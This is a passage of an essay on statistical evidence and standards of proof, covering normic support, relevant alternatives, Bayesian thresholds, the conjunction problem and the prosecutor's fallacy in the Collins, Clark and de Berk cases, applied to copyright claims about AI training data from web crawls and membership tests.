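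DNA is the hardest case for Smith's standard. When a cold hit is the only evidence, an innocent person could match through contamination or a frame-up, but also by sheer chance, which would need no special explanation. The standard would therefore block a conviction, though US courts have convicted defendants on little more than such a match. Ross reports a related worry, from the philosopher Marcello Di Bello, that the standard would exclude fingerprints as well. Smith replies that prosecutors mostly use DNA against people already under suspicion, and that his standard applies to all the evidence together. He leaves open whether convictions on a match alone are a reason to distrust the convictions or the standard. He also admits that Enoch and colleagues explain why the law should care about sensitivity more fully than he can explain why it should care about normic support.

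The crawl clearly fails Smith's test, since a program that skips one page in ten may simply have skipped this one. The membership test resembles the DNA match. In the example, 45 of the 900 novels that the developer did not use test positive. If the novelist's book is one of them, there may be an explanation, such as readers posting long extracts online, or its score may have landed just above the cut-off for no particular reason. By Smith's reasoning about DNA, a positive result is therefore not enough by itself. That would change if an expert could trace every known false positive to a definite cause, because a further error would then need an explanation too.

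### Possibilities that the evidence leaves open

Georgi Gardiner, in *The Reasonable and the Relevant*, looks at which mistakes the evidence rules out. Her framework comes from a theory of knowledge, according to which knowing something requires evidence that rules out every relevant alternative. In her example, Matt, who knows his animals, sees a zebra at the zoo and knows what it is. Tim could not tell a zebra from an okapi, and zoos often keep okapis, so he does not know until he reads the sign. Neither can rule out a cleverly disguised mule, but that possibility is too far-fetched to be relevant. Moss builds on a similar idea, which a reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, traces to the philosopher David Lewis.

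Gardiner uses the idea to redefine the standards of proof without numbers. To meet the preponderance standard, a claimant must address the least remote possibilities of error. Clear and convincing evidence must also address some that are more remote, and proof beyond reasonable doubt must address ones more remote still. Evidence usually does this by dividing a possibility into more specific ones. A sign that reads "zebra" leaves open the possibility that the animal is an okapi, but the okapi would have to be mislabelled, which is a remote possibility. On this account, a lower probability can be better founded than a higher one. Gardiner describes a voter who reads on one site that her party has a 75% chance of winning, and on another that it has a 65% chance. The first site relies on opinion surveys from before the polls opened, while the second also uses turnout figures and early results.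 The second estimate is better founded because it takes more evidence into account.

On this approach, it is hard to say what makes a possibility remote. If improbability is enough, the framework becomes a probability threshold. Otherwise, a court would have to reject the crawl claim even if the program had used 9,999 of every 10,000 pages. Gardiner accepts that a possibility can be unlikely without being remote. In her example, a woman with one ticket in a 500-ticket lottery does not know that she will lose, because nothing in her evidence addresses the possibility that she wins. A defender of the framework would presumably reject the crawl claim for the same reason, which critics like Krauss would see as grounds for abandoning the framework.

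The woman who wrote the crawled page has no evidence about whether the program skipped it. That possibility of error is as close as one can be, so her claim fails even under the preponderance standard. The novelist's positive result rules out the cases where the developer skipped her novel and the score was low. It doesn't rule out the cases where the developer skipped the novel but the score was high anyway, because of extracts online, predictable prose or chance. An expert could make those cases more remote by searching for extracts and testing similar novels that the developer had certainly not used. That might satisfy the civil standard but not the criminal one.

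### Treating the defendant as an individual

The remaining complaint is directly moral. David Wasserman argued in the early 1990s that a court that relies on bare statistics "ignores the defendant's capacity to diverge from his associates or from his past". Ross, who quotes him, notes that this concern is most pressing when the statistics are about race or sex, because relying on them may add to a pattern of oppression or expose members of a group to more mistaken convictions.

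Thomson describes a case that this complaint does not explain. Tice and Simonson independently set out to kill Summers. Tice fires 95 shotgun pellets, Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that the pellet was Tice's is 95%, but Thomson expects readers to be uneasy about convicting him of murder. No one has to infer how Tice would behave, because he admits firing and the only uncertainty is whose pellet killed Summers. Krauss reports that Wasserman himself made an exception for evidence such as fingerprints, where the court does not infer what a defendant did from how often people do similar things. The pellet evidence seems to fall under the same exception. If it does, the unease about convicting Tice must have another source.

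Enoch and colleagues reject this complaint. They argue that a court that convicts on statistics punishes the defendant for the crime, as any court does, and that individuals can demand only a procedure that seldom makes mistakes. That reply seems inadequate for statistics about race, where the same people bear the mistakes again and again. It is hardly needed for the two claims against a developer, because the evidence in each is specific to the case. The membership test concerns one model and one novel, as a fingerprint concerns one finger. In the crawl, the percentage comes from the developer's own program, not from the habits of other companies.

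### Which claims survive

The table sets out where each objection leads when the positive test or the percentage is the author's only evidence.

| What the evidence may lack | 90% crawl | Positive membership test |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link (Thomson) | Probably barred | Allowed |
| Sensitivity (Enoch and colleagues) | Barred | Allowed |
| Good incentives (Enoch and colleagues) | Allowed | Allowed |
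| Knowledge (Moss) | Barred only if the page deserves the benefit of the doubt | Doubtful |
| Normic support (Smith) | Barred | Probably barred |
| Relevant alternatives (Gardiner) | Barred | Depends on the standard of proof |
| Individual treatment (Wasserman) | Allowed | Allowed |

A court that required a causal link or sensitivity would pay the novelist, whose claim is 64% likely to be true, and turn away the web page's author, whose claim is 90% likely. It would wrongly pay about 36 of every 100 novelists with a positive result and wrongly refuse about 90 of every 100 authors with pages in the crawl. Gardiner's example of the voter shows why someone might still prefer the better-founded 64%, but the voter is only reading the news, and nobody loses money if she trusts the wrong site.

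The intuitions behind the table may also be less reliable than they look. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, point out that readers of the blue bus example must accept the traffic figures without question and decide without obvious further evidence, such as a timetable. Readers may be resisting those instructions rather than the statistics. The crawl example has the same weakness, since anyone would want to test the model before deciding but readers are not allowed to. Steele and Colyvan also have no strong objection to convicting all 100 prisoners when 99 are guilty. They attribute the unease about real cases to doubts about the statistical model. On their account, there is no special ingredient that statistical evidence lacks.

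### When the statistics describe the company's own conduct

Ross notes in another paper that almost all the objections to the evidence itself apply to both civil and criminal cases. The moral objections apply less widely. Several were developed using examples like Joel and the prisoners, who would go to prison because of what people around them did. But an AI developer is a company, and the 90% figure describes its own conduct.

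The moral objections to statistical evidence seem weaker when the defendant is an AI developer. A program that picks pages at random has no associates and no character, so a court that relies on its setting does not disrespect anyone's autonomy. A company that faces thousands of claims can also absorb an occasional mistake in a way that a prisoner cannot. The developer is also at fault, which makes it more like Tice than Red Cab. Thomson observes that Red Cab did nothing wrong if it did not cause the accident, whereas Tice was gravely at fault whoever's pellet hit Summers.

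But Thomson herself does not think that Tice's guilt settles the matter. Attempted murder is a reason to convict him of attempted murder, and the developer's wrongs to other authors are likewise a reason to pay those authors. The author may even have a weaker claim than the people in the older cases. Summers is dead and the bus victim is injured whoever was responsible, but if the program skipped the author's page, she would be paid for a wrong that nobody did to her.

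Being a company has not protected defendants from naked statistics so far, but it has not made jurors accept them either. Most mock jurors would not hold the Blue Bus Company liable on its share of the traffic. That share counts lawful journeys, though, and does not measure how often the company's drivers run people over, whereas the 90% counts wrongful acts. Nobody seems to have asked mock jurors about a case like that, so it is uncertain whether they would react differently. The objections about sensitivity and normic support do not depend on who the defendant is. The developer would have made the same admission even if the program had skipped the page, whoever owned the program.

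Statistics about a defendant's own conduct can also do harm. Wasserman's sentence mentions a person's past as well as his associates, and Enoch and colleagues suggest that evidence of bad character is a kind of statistic about one individual. Courts usually exclude such evidence when deciding guilt. Enoch and colleagues add that it gives people a reason to avoid a bad record, but leaves those who already have one with less to gain from behaving well.

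So it matters what kind of conduct produced the percentage. The crawl involved one decision, which a machine then carried out 90% of the time. Suppose instead that a developer had promised to leave out any website whose owner objected, and that an audit found it had ignored 90% of the objections. An owner whose objection was not in the audit then sues. Different engineers may have handled the objections, in different months and under different managers, and some evidently honoured them. The company could fairly ask for evidence of how its staff had handled this owner's objection.

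## How do Bayesian accounts decide when evidence is enough?

Legal probabilists use Bayes' rule to work out how probable a claim is, and they set the required probability by considering the harm that mistaken verdicts do. They do not also require the evidence to have some special quality.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio to give the posterior odds, which then become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence. For the novelist whose book tested positive, the odds that the book was in the training data were 16 to 9. Suppose a former employee says he remembers seeing the book in the training files, and the judge thinks he is three times as likely to say so if it was there as if it was not. The odds rise to 48 to 9, a probability of about 84%.

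Multiplying like this is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the claim is true. *Trial by Mathematics* (Tribe, 1971) describes a robbery that lasted fifteen minutes, between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the suspect half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him look guiltier, but together they clear him, because they leave no fifteen-minute gap in which he could have committed the robbery. An author who runs two membership tests faces a milder version of the problem. If both tests measure how well the model predicts her prose, an unusually predictable book can cause false positives on both, so the second positive result adds little evidence.

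### The cost of being wrong

Let p be the probability of the claim after all the evidence. Let D be the cost of wrongly holding the defendant liable, and L the cost of wrongly clearing it. A correct verdict costs nothing. A court that holds the defendant liable is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)D. A court that clears the defendant has an expected cost of pL. Liability is the cheaper choice when:

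(1 − p)D < pL

Adding pD to both sides gives D < p(D + L), so the court should find liability when:

p > D / (D + L)

If wrongly holding someone liable is as bad as wrongly clearing them, the threshold is 1/2, which is the usual reading of the preponderance standard. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. The same formula can be used to calculate the ratio from a threshold. US judges on average gave 90% as the threshold for criminal convictions, which implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Their 73% for clear and convincing evidence implies a ratio of about 2.7.

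The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to L. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point to criticize judges who demand stronger proof simply because the stakes are high. Higher stakes usually make both mistakes worse, and multiplying D and L by the same number does not change the threshold. A billion-dollar claim against a developer therefore needs no stronger evidence than a small one, unless the extra money increases the harm of wrongful liability proportionally more than the harm of wrongly clearing the developer.

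The ratio changes with the remedy. If the court would order the developer to pay the author what a licence would have cost, wrongly ordering payment and wrongly refusing it cost roughly the same sum, so the threshold is about 50%. If the court would instead order the developer to destroy the model, which would cost it fifty times what the author stands to lose, the threshold is 50/51, or 98%. The novelist's original 64% would be enough to order payment but far too little to order destruction. Disclosure has a low threshold for the same reason. If needless disclosure is a quarter as harmful as wrongly ending a good claim, a judge should order it at any probability above 20%.

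Together, the two rules imply that the evidence is enough when the likelihood ratio times the prior odds exceeds D/L. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the novelist needs a likelihood ratio above 9 if D equals L, and above 90 if D is ten times L. Her test's ratio of 16 is enough in the first case but not in the second. The threshold assumes an all-or-nothing verdict, since a court that could award damages in proportion to the probability would not need one.

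### Kaplow and the people who are not in court

The formula treats the defendant's conduct as fixed and weighs the harm of misjudging it. Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, thinks this is the wrong calculation for most lawsuits, because liability is mainly meant to influence what people do before anyone sues. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless acts that a court might mistake for harmful ones.

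One of his examples is firms that consider dumping waste in a river. A firm's expected penalty is the chance that someone catches it, times the chance that a court finds it liable, times the size of the penalty. Lowering the threshold raises the chance of being found liable for guilty and innocent firms alike. If this raises the expected penalty for dumping from 100 to 110, firms that would gain between 100 and 110 from dumping no longer do it. If each act of dumping does 300 worth of harm, society's net gain is about 195 for each act prevented. But if the expected penalty for innocent firms also rises from 10 to 12, those whose lawful activity was worth between 10 and 12 give it up, at a loss of about 11 each. On these figures, the lower threshold is worthwhile unless it discourages more than about 18 lawful activities for each act of dumping it prevents.

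None of these quantities is the probability that the defendant did it. Kaplow concludes that the best threshold could be well above 50% in one area of law and well below it in another. He also shows that the probability of guilt depends partly on the law itself. Suppose 100 guilty and 100 innocent firms come to court, and a kind of evidence turns up against 10% of the guilty and 5% of the innocent. Two thirds of the firms facing that evidence are guilty. If the law then deters most wrongdoers, so that only 20 guilty firms come to court with the 100 innocent ones, only two sevenths of the firms facing the same evidence are guilty. A stricter standard can even lead to more wrongful findings, because innocent firms become bolder and more of them end up in court.

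For copyright claims, a low threshold would make developers wary of lawfully training on texts that a test could confuse with protected ones, such as out-of-copyright novels in a similar style. But a developer that keeps a reliable list of its training data can show that it left a book out, so a low threshold may deter lawful training much less than it would deter, say, surgeons, who cannot as easily prove that an operation went properly.

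The calculation is different when an authority decides what someone may do next, as with drug approvals and licences. The truth about the applicant then matters directly, and Kaplow's rule comes close to D/(D + L), with the actual harms and benefits filled in. He notes that an examiner should require more certainty before licensing a driver of hazardous loads than an ordinary driver. A regulator deciding whether a developer may release a model would face the same kind of decision.

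Kaplow admits that his factors are many and hard to measure. He also reports a moral objection from the evidence scholar Mike Redmayne, who thinks that the effects on other people's behaviour are irrelevant to a defendant's rights. If the best threshold for deterrence were 30%, a court applying it would sometimes hold a defendant liable while believing that it was probably innocent, which seems hard to justify to the defendant. Kaplow's analysis is more useful to a legislature choosing a standard for a whole class of claims than to a judge deciding a case against one developer.

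### Two elements at 70%

A probability threshold can give conflicting results when a claim has several elements. Suppose an author must prove that the developer trained on her novel and that she still holds the copyright, which an old contract may have given to her publisher. The evidence makes each element 70% probable. The elements are independent, so the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Courts usually consider the elements one at a time, in which case she wins, but a court that applied the 50% threshold to the whole claim would reject it.

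A claimant who must prove two independent elements would need a probability of about 71% on each to reach 50% overall, and a claimant who must prove three would need about 79%. This is the conjunction problem. It seems odd that a defendant can make every element harder to prove by disputing one more.

*Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (Cheng 2013) argues that under the civil standard, the court compares the probability of the claimant's story with that of the defendant's, and that the standard was never a threshold of 50%. The claimant wins if her story is more probable. The 50% figure comes from assuming that the defendant's story is just "the claimant's story is false". That assumption is harmless if the only question is whether a driver was speeding, but when a claim has several elements, Cheng argues, the defendant has to pick one account of what happened.

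| | She holds the copyright | Her publisher holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novel | 49% | 21% |
| Did not train on it | 21% | 9% |

The author claims that she owns the novel and that the developer trained on it, and the probability that both claims are true is 49%. The developer can reply that it trained on the novel but she does not own it (21%), that she owns the novel but the developer did not train on it (21%), or that both claims are false (9%). She wins because her account is more probable than each of these alternatives, and the developer may not add their probabilities together to make 51%.

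This rule matches what courts do, but 51 of every 100 authors who won on such evidence would have a bad claim. If a claim has three independent elements, each 60% likely, the claimant wins under Cheng's rule although the probability of being right on all three is 21.6%. The outcome also depends on how lawmakers divided the claim into elements, because Cheng lets a defendant combine possibilities within one element but not across several. He concedes that judging each story in isolation is almost certainly not the best rule if trials exist to maximise social welfare, but defends it on the assumption that they exist to settle on a single account of events.

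A strict probabilist can reject the author's claim because it is only 49% probable, and say that the mistake is checking the elements separately. This position is easier to accept than the example suggests, because the elements of real claims are seldom independent. If one element is 70% probable, and the other is 90% probable if the first is true, the whole claim is 63% probable.

### The better explanation

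Cheng hoped to reconcile the probabilists with two of their leading critics, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo. Allen and Pardo argue that jurors compare the two sides' explanations and accept the better one, rather than accumulating probabilities, much as a doctor chooses the diagnosis that best accounts for the symptoms. This theory, called relative plausibility, draws support from the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, who found that jurors organise evidence into stories. In a criminal trial, Allen and Pardo would allow a conviction only if there is a plausible explanation of guilt and no plausible explanation of innocence.

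Relative plausibility avoids the conjunction problem because the court compares whole stories, and it does not require anyone to invent a number. It also gives a reason to reject the blue bus claim. "A Blue Bus Company bus hit her" and "another company's bus hit her" explain the accident equally well, and neither explains the company's share of the buses.

The law professor Kevin Clermont objects that the law doesn't require a defendant to offer a competing account. A developer may simply say that the author has not proved her case. Cheng replies that the jury will then build the best story it can for the defendant. The better of two stories may still be improbable, but Cheng thinks judges weed out most such cases by requiring enough evidence before a claim goes to the jury.

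A harder question is what makes one explanation better than another. If "better" means "more probable", relative plausibility is close to Cheng's theory. If it means simpler or more coherent, a court could prefer an explanation that it considers less likely to be true. In the novelist's case, training on her book explains the positive test neatly, while a false positive, which occurs for 5% of unused novels, explains hardly anything. But if the developer has used only one novel in 100, a false positive is more probable.

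### Where does the prior come from?

Cheng's comparison still needs prior odds, and he thinks fairness requires a civil court to start the two sides level, at 1 to 1. The posterior odds then equal the likelihood ratio, so a claimant wins whenever her evidence is more probable if her story is true than if the defendant's is.

This gives a purely probabilistic reason to reject naked statistics. The Blue Bus Company would have 80% of the blue buses no matter whose bus hit the car, so its market share has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and the claim fails. For the same reason, Cheng would reject the claim against a gatecrasher even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had not paid. In the 90% crawl, the developer would have made the same admission whether or not its program picked the author's page, so the author's claim fails too. The novelist's claim succeeds because the evidence for it has a likelihood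 ratio of 16.

However, Cheng's rule gets this result by ignoring the most important figure, the 80%. Tribe pointed out that such statistics only give a court its starting prior. A Bayesian who uses the 80% as the prior, and learns nothing else, ends at 80%. By fixing the prior at 50%, Cheng's rule ignores base rates that courts need in other cases. If the developer had used one novel in 100, the novelist would win even though the claim had only a 14% probability of being true. Cheng accepts that a system with a fixed prior uses only "half the picture" and is less accurate as a result. He also reports an objection from the evidence scholar Richard Friedman, who sees no reason to think a claim is as likely true as false merely because someone has made it.

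If the prior is not 1 to 1 by decree, someone has to estimate it. The effect on the novelist's claim is large:

| Prior probability that the developer used the novel | Probability after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 1% | 14% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 25% | 84% |
| 50% | 94% |

Critics of Bayesian methods consider this a serious weakness because two honest judges with different priors could reach opposite verdicts. But the judges don't have to agree on an exact prior. With a likelihood ratio of 16, any prior above 1 in 17, or about 6%, gives a probability above 50%. The court only has to decide whether the developer probably used more than 6% of novels like hers, and the developer can produce evidence if it thinks the share was lower. A test with a higher likelihood ratio would reduce the disagreement further.

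The phrase "novels like hers" obscures the reference class problem, which is that every case belongs to many groups and the frequency can differ between them. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 novels were on a pirate website, and that 80 of the 100 novels the developer used were among them. The prior probability that the developer used a novel is then 40% if it was on the site and 2.5% if it was not. After a positive test, these probabilities rise to 91% and 29%. Both are compatible with the 64% for all the novels that tested positive.

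One answer is to use the frequency for the narrowest group with good data, 91% or 29%, whichever applies, because it reflects more of what the court knows. But a group defined by publisher, genre, year and length might contain only four books, too few for a useful frequency. A witness's error rate raises the same problem of choosing a group, since it may come from occasions with better light. The crawl avoids this problem because the program gave every page the same chance.

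### Tribe's case against mathematics at trial

In 1970 the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed using Bayes' rule in jury trials. They imagined a woman stabbed to death after a quarrel with her boyfriend. The knife has a palm print like his, a type found in one person in 1,000. Each juror would estimate the probability of guilt from the other evidence, and an expert would then use a chart to show how much the print should raise that estimate. A juror who started at 25% would end at 99.7%.

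Tribe wrote his article largely in reply. He doubted that jurors could turn a vague suspicion into a number, and thought a juror might choose 0.33 over 0.43 by pure chance. He also argued that Finkelstein and Fairley had wrongly assumed in their example that a guilty boyfriend was certain to leave a matching print, and that an innocent one could match only by coincidence. A killer can wear gloves, and someone else can plant the boyfriend's knife. If there is a 10% chance that a guilty man leaves no matching print, and a 10% chance that an innocent man has been framed, the likelihood ratio drops from 1,000 to about 9, and the probability of guilt from 99.7% to 75%.

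Tribe took this as evidence of a general danger, which he called the dwarfing of soft variables. Even two experts had forgotten the risk of a frame-up because, unlike the rarity of the print, it had no figure attached. He expected jurors to do worse. They might also mistake the 1 in 1,000 for the probability of innocence, an error now called the prosecutor's fallacy, or concentrate on who held the knife and neglect whether that person meant to kill. He thought a calculation that was exact in some parts and vague in others could produce more mistakes than no calculation at all.

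The usual reply is that Tribe found the error by using Bayes' rule. He acknowledged this in a footnote crediting the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, where he says he objects to the formal use of mathematics at trial, not to mathematical analysis in general. He also allowed that a professional body with the time and skill could learn to avoid these mistakes. His argument therefore applies less strongly to a regulator, or to a judge with a court-appointed expert, than to a jury. The dwarfing problem still applies to claims about AI models. A membership test comes with a stated false positive rate, but nobody has a figure for the chance that readers had posted long extracts of this book on a forum.

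### When one model supplies the probability

Steele and Colyvan trace the unease about real cases to doubts about the statistics. They make the same kind of correction that Tribe made to the palm print, and build a general account on it. Their main example is John Puckett's case. In 2004 investigators compared DNA from a 1972 murder in San Francisco with 338,000 profiles in California's offender database, and only Puckett's matched. An expert told the jury that a random person had a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. The jurors also heard that Puckett had lived in the area and had a conviction for sexual assault, and they found him guilty.

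If the sample came from the killer and the laboratory made no mistake, the match multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.1 million. Steele and Colyvan call uncertainty about such assumptions meta-uncertainty. If it is as likely as not that someone mixed up the sample in 30 years of storage, this multiplier, the likelihood ratio, falls by at least half. A small chance of a false match can lower it much more. If there were one chance in 10,000 that some error would produce a match with Puckett whether or not he was guilty, the ratio would fall to about 10,000. Reducing the chance of a coincidental match below 1 in 1.1 million would then barely raise it.

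All evidence depends on assumptions, but Steele and Colyvan give two reasons why naked statistics are especially vulnerable to mistaken ones. First, an exact figure distracts people from the assumptions behind it, whereas any lawyer knows to ask whether a witness could see properly. Second, a claim that rests on one line of evidence has no other support if an assumption behind that evidence is wrong. In the DNA case, a second laboratory's analysis would guard against an error in the first laboratory, but not against a mix-up in storage. A second sample from the scene would guard against the mix-up, but not against a flaw in the science of matching. A claim that rests on a single eyewitness has the same weakness, and Steele and Colyvan accept that courts should be more cautious about those cases too.

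Often nobody can say exactly how large the doubt is, so careful people arrive at a range of probabilities. When the whole range lies above the threshold, the verdict is clear. When part of it lies below, Steele and Colyvan leave open what a court should do. It could accept that either verdict is reasonable, or hold the defendant liable only if every reasonable estimate is above the threshold. The stricter rule fits the common unease better, and under it a probability can be too uncertain to act on even when the best estimate is high.

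The novelist's claim is in this position. Her 64% assumes a false positive rate of 5%, which the expert measured on other books. If the rate for formulaic crime novels like hers is really 10%, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability is 47%. If the court thinks the two rates equally credible, its average estimate is about 55%, which is enough under the cost formula when the two mistakes are equally bad. A court that requires every reasonable estimate to pass would reject her claim, in effect treating wrongful liability as the worse mistake, which is odd in a dispute over money. That stricter rule makes more sense if the judge has a third choice, for example postponing the verdict while an expert tests the model on a few hundred crime novels that the developer certainly did not use.

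Tribe gives Bayesians another reason to distrust a bare statistic. A claimant who offers only a company's market share may have looked for better evidence and not liked what she found. Unless she can explain why she has nothing else, he argues, a rational court might put the probability that the company is responsible below 50% even if its share is 80%. On this view, Steele and Colyvan's doubts about the figure and Tribe's doubts about the missing evidence are both ordinary reasons for lowering a probability. They account for much of the discomfort with a case like Betty Smith's, where nobody knew how many chartered buses were about that night or whether she could have found a passenger.

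Neither reason is likely to bring the probability below 50% in the case of the 90% crawl. Suppose that a membership test as good as the novelist's exists for web pages, and that the author has run it, got a negative result and kept quiet. The odds in her favor fall from 9 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1, which is still a probability of 65%. Even if an error in the 90% figure would mean that the program never crawled her page, the probability drops below 50% only if there is more than a 44% chance that the figure is wrong. The figure is the developer's own, about its own program, so a Bayesian court would find for the author unless the developer could explain why its admission was so unreliable.

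## Which mistakes with probability have misled courts?

A Bayesian calculation is only as reliable as its inputs. In several well-known trials, an expert or a lawyer gave the court a tiny probability that was wrong, or that was the probability of something other than what the court had to decide. These were all criminal trials, but anyone who reports a test result about an AI model can make the same mistakes.

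### Multiplying chances that are not independent

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. She saw a young blonde woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blonde ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested a married couple, Janet and Malcolm Collins, who roughly fitted these descriptions. Brooks could not identify Janet, and the neighbour had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up, where he appeared without a beard.

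The prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events all occurring is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself: 1 in 10 for a yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache, 1 in 10 for a Black man with a beard, 1 in 10 for a woman with a ponytail, 1 in 3 for a blonde woman and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product is 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted both defendants.

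In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California reversed Malcolm's conviction (Janet had not appealed). The prosecutor had offered no evidence for any of the six figures and no proof that the characteristics were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches, so the share of men with both is close to 1 in 10, not the 1 in 40 that multiplication gives. Correcting for that overlap alone would change 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3 million.

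A similar multiplication helped to convict Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose baby sons died suddenly in 1996 and 1998. At her murder trial in 1999, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of a cot death (a sudden, unexplained infant death) at 1 in 8,543 for a family with none of three known risk factors, such as a smoker in the home. He squared this to get a 1 in 73 million chance of two such deaths, and compared it to backing an 80-to-1 winner of the Grand National, a British horse race, four years running.

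Squaring is correct only if a first cot death in a family does not make a second more likely. But brothers share genes and a home, and the study that produced the 1 in 8,543 figure carried a warning that it had not allowed for other factors that run in families. One of the study's editors, testifying for the defence, told the jury that squaring was not legitimate. If a first death raised the chance of a second to 1 in 100, for example, the chance of both would be about 1 in 850,000.

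An expert in a copyright case could make the same mistake with membership tests. Suppose she runs three tests on a novel, each with a false positive rate of 5%, and all three are positive. Multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 8,000 chance that a book the developer didn't use would test positive on all three. If each test has a likelihood ratio of 16, as in the novelist's case, multiplying the ratios would raise a prior of 10% to 99.8%. But if predictable prose produces false positives on all three tests at once, the correct probability may be barely above the 64% that one test gives. She can check this by running all three tests on several thousand books that the developer certainly did not use and counting how many test positive every time.

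### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor in the Collins case also invited the jury to infer that there was only one chance in 12 million that the defendants were innocent. Even if his arithmetic had been right, that figure would have been the chance that a random couple fit the description. The prosecutor's fallacy is the mistake of treating the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence.

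The court showed in an appendix how much the two probabilities can differ. If 12 million couples might have been in the area, the prosecutor's figure implies that one of them fits the description on average. The chance that none fits is about 37%, as is the chance that exactly one does, and the chance that two or more do is about 26%. The witnesses saw one such couple, which rules out "none", so the chance that there was at least one more is 26 out of 63, or about 42%. This result depends heavily on the number of couples, which the court admitted nobody could determine. With 3 million couples the chance would be about 12%, which is still far more than 1 in 12 million.

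English courts encountered the fallacy in DNA cases. The statistician David Balding explains in *Probable cause?* that prosecution witnesses at Andrew Deen's trial confused a 1 in 3 million chance of seeing the DNA evidence if Deen was innocent with a 1 in 3 million chance that he was innocent. The Court of Appeal overturned Deen's conviction in 1993, partly because of this error.

Meadow's figure could cause the same confusion. He told the jury that two cot deaths in one family would happen by chance about once in a hundred years in Britain. To use that figure, the jury also had to know how often a parent in such a family murders two babies. If that also happens about once in a hundred years, the two explanations are equally probable before anyone looks at the medical evidence. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report commissioned by the Royal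 Statistical Society's forensic section, makes the same comparison for nurses and doctors. A cluster of deaths might be a million times more probable if the nurse is a murderer than if it arose by chance. Coincidence can still be the more likely explanation, because perhaps one health worker in several million is a serial killer.

The judge at Clark's trial warned the jury that "we do not convict people in these courts on statistics", and the jury convicted her by ten votes to two. At her first appeal, in 2000, the judges accepted that the 1 in 73 million figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but they upheld the convictions because they thought the rest of the evidence was overwhelming. The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) described the case as an example of a medical expert "making a serious statistical error". The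 Court of Appeal, in *Clark, R v* (2003), quashed both convictions, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in Harry's spinal fluid. It added that the statistics would probably have been enough on their own to quash them, and suspected that the Grand National comparison had a major effect on the jury despite the judge's warning.

The prosecutor's fallacy would treat a test's 1% false positive rate as a 1% chance that an AI developer is innocent. Suppose a developer used 100 of 10,000 similar novels to train a model, and a test catches 80% of the used novels and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 80 novels that the developer used and 99 that it did not. If an author knows only that her novel was flagged, the chance that the developer never used it is 99 in 179, or about 55%.

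### The same mistake in the defendant's favour

Defence lawyers can misuse the same figures. Suppose a DNA profile occurs in one person in a million, so about 26 men in the United Kingdom have it. In the defence attorney's fallacy, the lawyer for a man who matches argues that he is only one of the 26, so the chance of his guilt is 1 in 26 and the match is almost worthless. That figure is right only if the other 25 men are as likely as the defendant to be guilty, but they usually live far from the crime scene.

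The Court of Appeal addressed the argument in *Regina v Doheny, Adams* (1996). The judges said that a match would mean little if the suspect had a convincing alibi at the other end of England, but that it would seem "almost incredible" for two of the 26 men to have been near the crime. A simple calculation supports them. If the culprit was certainly one of 100,000 local men, and nothing else distinguishes them, the prior odds that the defendant is guilty are about 1 to 100,000. The match multiplies those odds by a million, to 10 to 1, which is a probability of about 91%.

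A developer could make this mistake too. It might argue that the world's libraries hold millions of books, that a test with a false positive rate of 1% would flag tens of thousands of them by accident, and that the claimant's novel is just one of those. That would be a fair reply if the claimant had picked her novel at random from all the books in the world. But if the developer downloaded a pirate library containing the novel and trained on one in five of its books, the prior odds are 1 to 4. If the test has a true positive rate of 80%, a positive result multiplies those odds by 80 (80% / 1%), to 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

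### Counting the evidence after choosing the suspect

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at a children's hospital in The Hague, where a baby died unexpectedly on 4 September 2001. A doctor registered the death as natural, but later that day, according to the statistician Richard Gill's slides, *Learning from Lucia*, a colleague reported that de Berk had been on duty again. By the next day the hospital was treating the death as unnatural, and within two weeks staff there and at another hospital had attributed more than 30 deaths and other incidents to her.

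The prosecutor asked a statistician, Henk Elffers, whether chance could explain her presence at so many incidents. The table gives the counts he used. The last column is the probability that a nurse who worked as many shifts as she did would be present at at least that many incidents, if the incidents fell on shifts at random.

| Ward | All shifts | Her shifts | All incidents | In her shifts | Probability |
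|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 | 1 in 9 million |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 in 73 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers multiplied the first probability by 27, the number of nurses on the children's ward, because any of them might have attracted suspicion. He then multiplied the three results and got 1 in 342 million. In 2003 the court sentenced de Berk to life in prison.

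In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2006), Meester, Collins and colleagues, two of whom had testified for the defence, identified several faults in Elffers's calculation. One was multiplying the probabilities for the three wards to get the final figure, which would be wrong even if the wards were independent. For a nurse with ordinary luck, the probability of meeting at least as many incidents as she did is about one in two on each ward. Multiplying those halves over 100 wards gives about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing unusual has happened. A standard method for combining independent results, which corrects for the number of multiplications, combines Elffers's three probabilities into about 1 in 1.6 million.

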